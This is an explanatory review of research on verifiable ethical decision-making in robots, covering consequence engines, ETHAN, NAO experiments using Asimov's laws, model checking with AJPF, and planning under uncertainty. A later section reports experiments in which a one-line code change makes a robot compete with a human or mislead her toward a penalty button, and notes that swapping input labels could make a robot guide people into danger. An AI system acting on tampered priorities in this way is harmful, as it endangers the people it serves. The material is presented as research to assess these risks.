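At the end of their 2015 paper, Dennis and colleagues listed limits of their language for consequence engines. It puts every human outcome before every robot outcome, however unequal the harms. It ignores context, looks only one action ahead and depends on a simulator for its predictions. It also uses whatever ethical priorities people write into it. Later projects, most involving Dennis, have made some progress on each of these limits.

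### Grave harm to the robot and slight harm to a human

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that can avoid its own destruction only by moving "too close" to a human. Most people would presumably allow this. But if being too close scores 1 for the human and destruction scores 10 for the robot, where higher scores are worse, the engine discards the action that would save the robot, because it compares the human's scores first and prefers 0 to 1. Scoring "too close" as 0 would solve this case, but then nothing would stop the robot from crowding people at other times.

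A weighted sum like the e-puck's can handle the example, an ability that Dennis's rewrite lost. With a weight of 3 on the human's value, the penalty is 3 for moving too close and 10 for destruction, so the robot moves.

One solution is to rank kinds of harm instead of kinds of actor. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program they built with others and tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. ETHAN orders plans by the principles they would violate, and it treats "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft" as separate principles. A similar list could rank the robot's destruction as worse than crowding a human but less bad than injuring one. Someone has to decide the order, but the result can still be model checked. Dennis, Fisher and their co-authors verified that ETHAN only selects a plan that violates a principle if all the other plans are worse.

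Another option is to treat some outcomes as good enough and stop comparing them. Bremner and colleagues, including Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, did this in 2019 with a new robot.

### Two NAO robots and Asimov's laws

The new experiments used two NAO humanoid robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena that contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. One robot was the proxy human and walked at about 2 cm per second. The other was the ethical robot and walked at about 4 cm per second. Each stopped if it came within 0.5 m of the other.

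About once a second, the ethical robot's software goes through the following steps.

1. The ordinary controller proposes A and B as destinations, and a simulation predicts what would happen to both robots in each case.
2. If the proxy human would end up too close to danger in every case, a planner adds three points on her predicted path. The first is the earliest point where the robot could intercept her, and the other two are further along.
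3. The simulation predicts the outcome for each of these points too.
4. A decision module compares all the options and selects one.

The e-puck's engine had scored a grid of 30 points every time. Bremner and colleagues doubt that this would work outside a highly constrained arena, so their planner proposes a rescue only when one seems necessary. They concede that their method for finding interception points does not generalise well either.

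The decision module uses Asimov's three laws as a test code. It compares options first by the human's safety, then by obedience to her orders, then by the robot's own safety. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and say they are not a viable code of machine ethics. They also added two tie-breakers. If the human is far from danger, the robot prefers a point where it can wait longer for her, and if she is close to danger, it prefers a shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes an earlier version that combined everything into one desirability score.

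The threshold for the human's safety was 1.5 m in most of the experiments. All options that keep her at least that far from danger count as equally safe for her. Suppose one option leaves the human 1.6 m from danger and the robot 2 m from it, while another leaves the human at 2.5 m and the robot at 0.3 m. A strict comparison would choose the second option because it keeps the human 0.9 m farther from danger. With the threshold, the two options tie for the human, so if she has given no order, the robot chooses the first to protect itself.

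But if the first option left her at 1.4 m, the robot would choose the second and endanger itself, even though the experimenters counted danger as starting at 1 m. The threshold stops trivial differences from determining the robot's choice, but below it the human's outcome still has absolute priority. Bremner and colleagues call their ordering strict and universal.

They report five experiments.

| Experiment | Set-up | What the ethical robot did |
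|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The proxy human stands still and the robot's own goal is A, the dangerous object | Walked to B instead |
| Obedience | The same, but the proxy human has ordered the robot to go to A | Walked to A |
| Save human | The proxy human walks towards A and the robot's goal is B | Intercepted her, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | The proxy human walks towards A and has ordered the robot to go there too | Intercepted her, then went to A |
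| Save human with tie-breakers | As in "save human", with the tie-breakers switched on and smaller danger distances | Intercepted her on her path, closer to A, then went to B |

The obedience trial shows how strict the ordering is, since an order with no stated purpose is enough to send the robot into danger.

Each result is from a single trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several with the same settings. They do not say how many trials they ran or whether any failed, so the results show that the robot can behave this way but not how reliably it does. The trials also used only one proxy human. The e-puck had a perfect record with one too, but it failed in some trials after Winfield's group added a second.

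### What AJPF verified about the decision module

Nothing had linked Dennis's earlier proofs to the Python code on the e-puck. Bremner and colleagues wrote the NAO's decision module in Python with a library for BDI agents, and a tool automatically translated its rules into a form that AJPF could check. This improved on the earlier work, but the translation does not cover the Python functions that calculate and compare distances. AJPF treats their results as inputs and tries every combination. For full assurance, the group recommends building a model checker that works on Python directly.

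They checked three properties, one for each law:

- **First law.** If the robot selects a task that puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would put her in greater danger.
- **Second law.** If the robot selects a task that takes it further from its ordered destination than the alternative would, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- **Third law.** If the robot selects a task that is more dangerous for itself than the alternative, the alternative would be worse for the human or take the robot further from its ordered destination.

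This list follows the paper's wording rather than its formulas, because two of the printed formulas appear to have symbols swapped. The first, read literally, would forbid the robot from selecting a task that is better for the human.

When the robot had two tasks to choose from, AJPF proved each property in under a minute, after exploring 1,192 states. With three tasks, the group stopped the check after a week. They also tried to prove that the robot always selects some task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. AJPF had allowed the comparisons to form a cycle, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. In that case no task is best, so the module selects nothing.

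Bremner and colleagues therefore told AJPF to assume that the comparisons are never circular. With this assumption it proved all four properties for three tasks, at about three days each and with some 1.7 million states for each of the three laws. The assumption is reasonable because every task has a single predicted distance, which is either good enough or ranked numerically, and a numerical ranking cannot be circular. But the guarantee now depends on the unchecked Python functions working properly, and on the last tie-breaker never giving two tasks exactly the same value, since neither would then be the best.

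The authors also seem to have miscounted the tasks. They state that three are enough to verify the module because the planner adds three, but in the rescue trials the module compared five options: the two objects and the three interception points. An error that appears only with five options is unlikely in a program that compares them in pairs, but AJPF did not rule it out.

Bremner and colleagues write that verification can show a robot acting "for the right reasons". A reason here is a comparison between predicted outcomes. The robot walks to an interception point because the predicted outcomes of its other options are worse under the three laws. In the "save human" trial, the simulated travel times were somewhat wrong, so the robot approached the proxy human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The proxy stopped only because its own collision avoidance switched on. If it had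 got past, the robot would still have acted for the right reasons in this sense, and the proof would still have held.

The robot also keeps a log of its options, their scores and the rule it applied. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out which options it had rejected.

### Dependence on the simulator

The NAO software still needs a simulator, but it tolerates more simulator error. The 1.5 m threshold is half a metre more than the distance that counts as dangerous. Preferring a longer wait also helps, because a robot that plans to arrive early can be a little late and still arrive in time. In the trial with the tie-breakers, the robot intercepted the proxy human on her path, although much closer to the dangerous object.

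Neither margin helps if the simulator is wrong about what the person is doing. It assumes that she walks in a straight line towards an object and that she does not know which objects are dangerous. The robot would get in the way of someone who knew about the danger and intended to stop short of it.

Bremner and colleagues also describe a way to check, while a robot operates, whether the assumptions made during verification still hold. Engineers write down these assumptions, and software turns them into both the environment for AJPF and a monitor for the deployed robot. If the world violates an assumption, the monitor can detect that the robot is in an "unverified" state. The robot could then stop or call for help, though its predictions would be no better.

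Dennis and Fisher argue that simulating movement can predict collisions but is no use for detecting threats to a person's free will, and is probably not enough to protect privacy within a family. A home robot might need to ask a smoker whether he knows the risks, for example, and leave him alone if he does. They propose a separate component for each value, with a central "arbiter" that weighs the evidence from all of them. They present this as a design for future work and do not claim that it solves the problems they list.

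### Context

The 2015 engine rates a given outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. Dennis and colleagues thought this too simple for robots in the home, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report. For example, telling a carer where a resident is might be intrusive on an ordinary evening but the right thing to do if the resident has had a bad fall.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) attach a logical condition to each set of values. When the condition is true, the agent switches to those values before it judges its options. In one example, a smart home system decides whether to turn off a light. Having the light off is worth 1, and poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening but 0 at night. Turning off the light therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night, so the system leaves it on until people go to bed.

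The group then used AJPF to check an agent that can turn on lights or a games console, or evacuate the house. AJPF tried every combination and sequence of contexts and proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate. This held both for an agent that adds up utilities and for one that first applies Kant's principle against using people merely as a means. (The Kantian agent will turn on the console to keep the children quiet while a parent wraps the children's presents, but not while the parent watches television.) Like the earlier proofs, this one covers only what the agent believes and tries to do, so it does not rule out failures caused by a broken smoke detector or a locked door.

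The method requires that two contexts that can occur together never give different values to the same thing. The authors leave conflicting contexts to future work. For example, privacy and reporting conflict if a resident who has asked not to be monitored falls over. Somebody would have to write a context for that case and decide in advance what the robot should do.

### Sequences of actions and uncertain outcomes

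An engine that considers only its next action can put the robot in a position where every remaining action is bad. The robot in the grid got into a similar position when it moved to the corner from which the hole blocked its path to human 2. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), which Dennis co-wrote, instead compares whole policies. A policy fixes an action for every situation and time step.

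Their test case is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as a loss of 10, stealing has an expected loss of 5, while waiting for both hours has an expected loss of 8.4, since Hal's chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

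Here even an engine that looks one hour ahead would steal, because waiting an hour has an expected loss of 6. If Hal's risk of dying were 40% an hour, the expected loss from waiting an hour would be 4, which is less than the loss of 5 from stealing. The engine would therefore wait, and an hour later it would wait again for the same reason. Over both hours, Hal's chance of dying would be 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, for an expected loss of 6.4, so a planner that considers both hours would steal at the start.

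Kolker and colleagues do not want to rely on expected losses alone, partly because enough minor injuries would then add up to a death, as the three bumps did in Dennis's engine. They use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) had applied to single actions. For each way a policy might turn out, the planner checks whether someone looking back could fairly criticise the choice. A criticism counts only if an alternative could have turned out better and had better prospects at the time of the decision. For example, a company might choose between making a beauty product and researching a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. It could be criticised for passing up the drug, but not for researching it and failing, because that risk was reasonable. The planner adds up the criticisms,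 weighted by how likely each outcome is, and chooses the policy with the lowest total.

In a longer version of the insulin case, the result depended on how Carla's and Hal's interests were ranked. When Carla's came strictly before Hal's, the planner chose a policy with no expected loss for her and a loss of 10.2 for him. When the two ranked equally, it chose a policy with an expected loss of 1.1 for her and 8.9 for him. Adding a rule against stealing, also of equal rank, did not change these losses but raised the criticism score from 0.109 to 0.237. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. These results come from one case study and are much weaker evidence than an exhaustive check of the program.

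### Who sets the priorities

All these systems follow priorities that people give them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. One alternative is to learn the priorities from experts. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey describes GENETH, a program that derives a principle for choosing between actions from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. The priorities still come from people, but the ethicists judge cases instead of writing the rule.

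Priorities that come from outside are also easy to replace. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had a NAO robot help a proxy human choose between two buttons, one with a reward and one with a penalty. The robot had information about which was which. If the proxy human walked towards the wrong button, the robot waved its arms to point out the right one, and the proxy human changed course.

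The robot chose among five actions by giving each a desirability score. In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the formulas. Each robot's own score, q, depends on its predicted final distance from the wrong button. It is about 0.08 at the button and almost 1 a metre away. A single line of code then determined the robot's character:

- **Helpful:** desirability = q(human)
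- **Competitive:** desirability = q(robot)
- **Aggressive:** desirability = −q(human)

The competitive robot went straight to the correct button and sometimes blocked the proxy human's way. The aggressive robot pointed her to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing.

A proof about the original program does not apply to the changed one, but repeating the check would expose similar changes to Dennis's engine. An engine that put the robot first, or that preferred worse outcomes for humans, would violate the human-fall property. The check is therefore useful against tampering if someone runs it on the installed program after every update, and if whoever changes the program cannot also change the properties. It does not protect against false inputs. An attacker who swapped the labels on the safe and dangerous objects could make the robot steer people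 towards danger while every proof about its decision module remained true.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who adjust the ethical settings and, above all, hackers. They argue that a robot with explicit ethical rules is especially vulnerable because a few rules control so much of its behaviour. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, as long as legislation backed them up. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

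The experiment shows that someone with access to the code can easily make the change, but it is less convincing as a case against explicit rules. The aggressive robot was effective because it could predict what the human would do, and any robot that helps people needs some of that ability, with or without ethical rules. Although a short, explicit rule is easy to corrupt, people can also inspect it easily. Dennis, Bentzen and their co-authors acknowledge that their own method could encode unethical behaviour, but they think clear encodings make it harder to develop and deploy a deliberately unethical system.

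Model checking can show that a program follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is good. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, count the 2015 work among the few proposals for ethical machines that include a formal evaluation. They list it alongside proofs in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, and an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choices with an ethicist's. The Turing test can cast doubt on the ranking, but only for the dilemmas it includes. Dyoub and Lisi's own method represents ethical risk as a matter of degree and checks a set of rules for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy, but rules that pass all four checks could still give priority to the wrong person.

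The robot ranks numbers without understanding why falling into a hole is bad, and it would push people in if someone changed a sign in the calculation. One could therefore object that this isn't ethics. Winfield's group had largely conceded the point in 2014 by claiming only that their robot was "minimally ethical". Bremner and colleagues similarly deny that a robot must be a full moral agent, able to justify its ethical choices, and ask only that its reasoning take ethical considerations into account. Vanderelst and Winfield add that robots are tools and that people are always responsible for what robots do. This seems a fair answer, since a person walking towards a hole benefits from being stopped whether or not the robot understands why.
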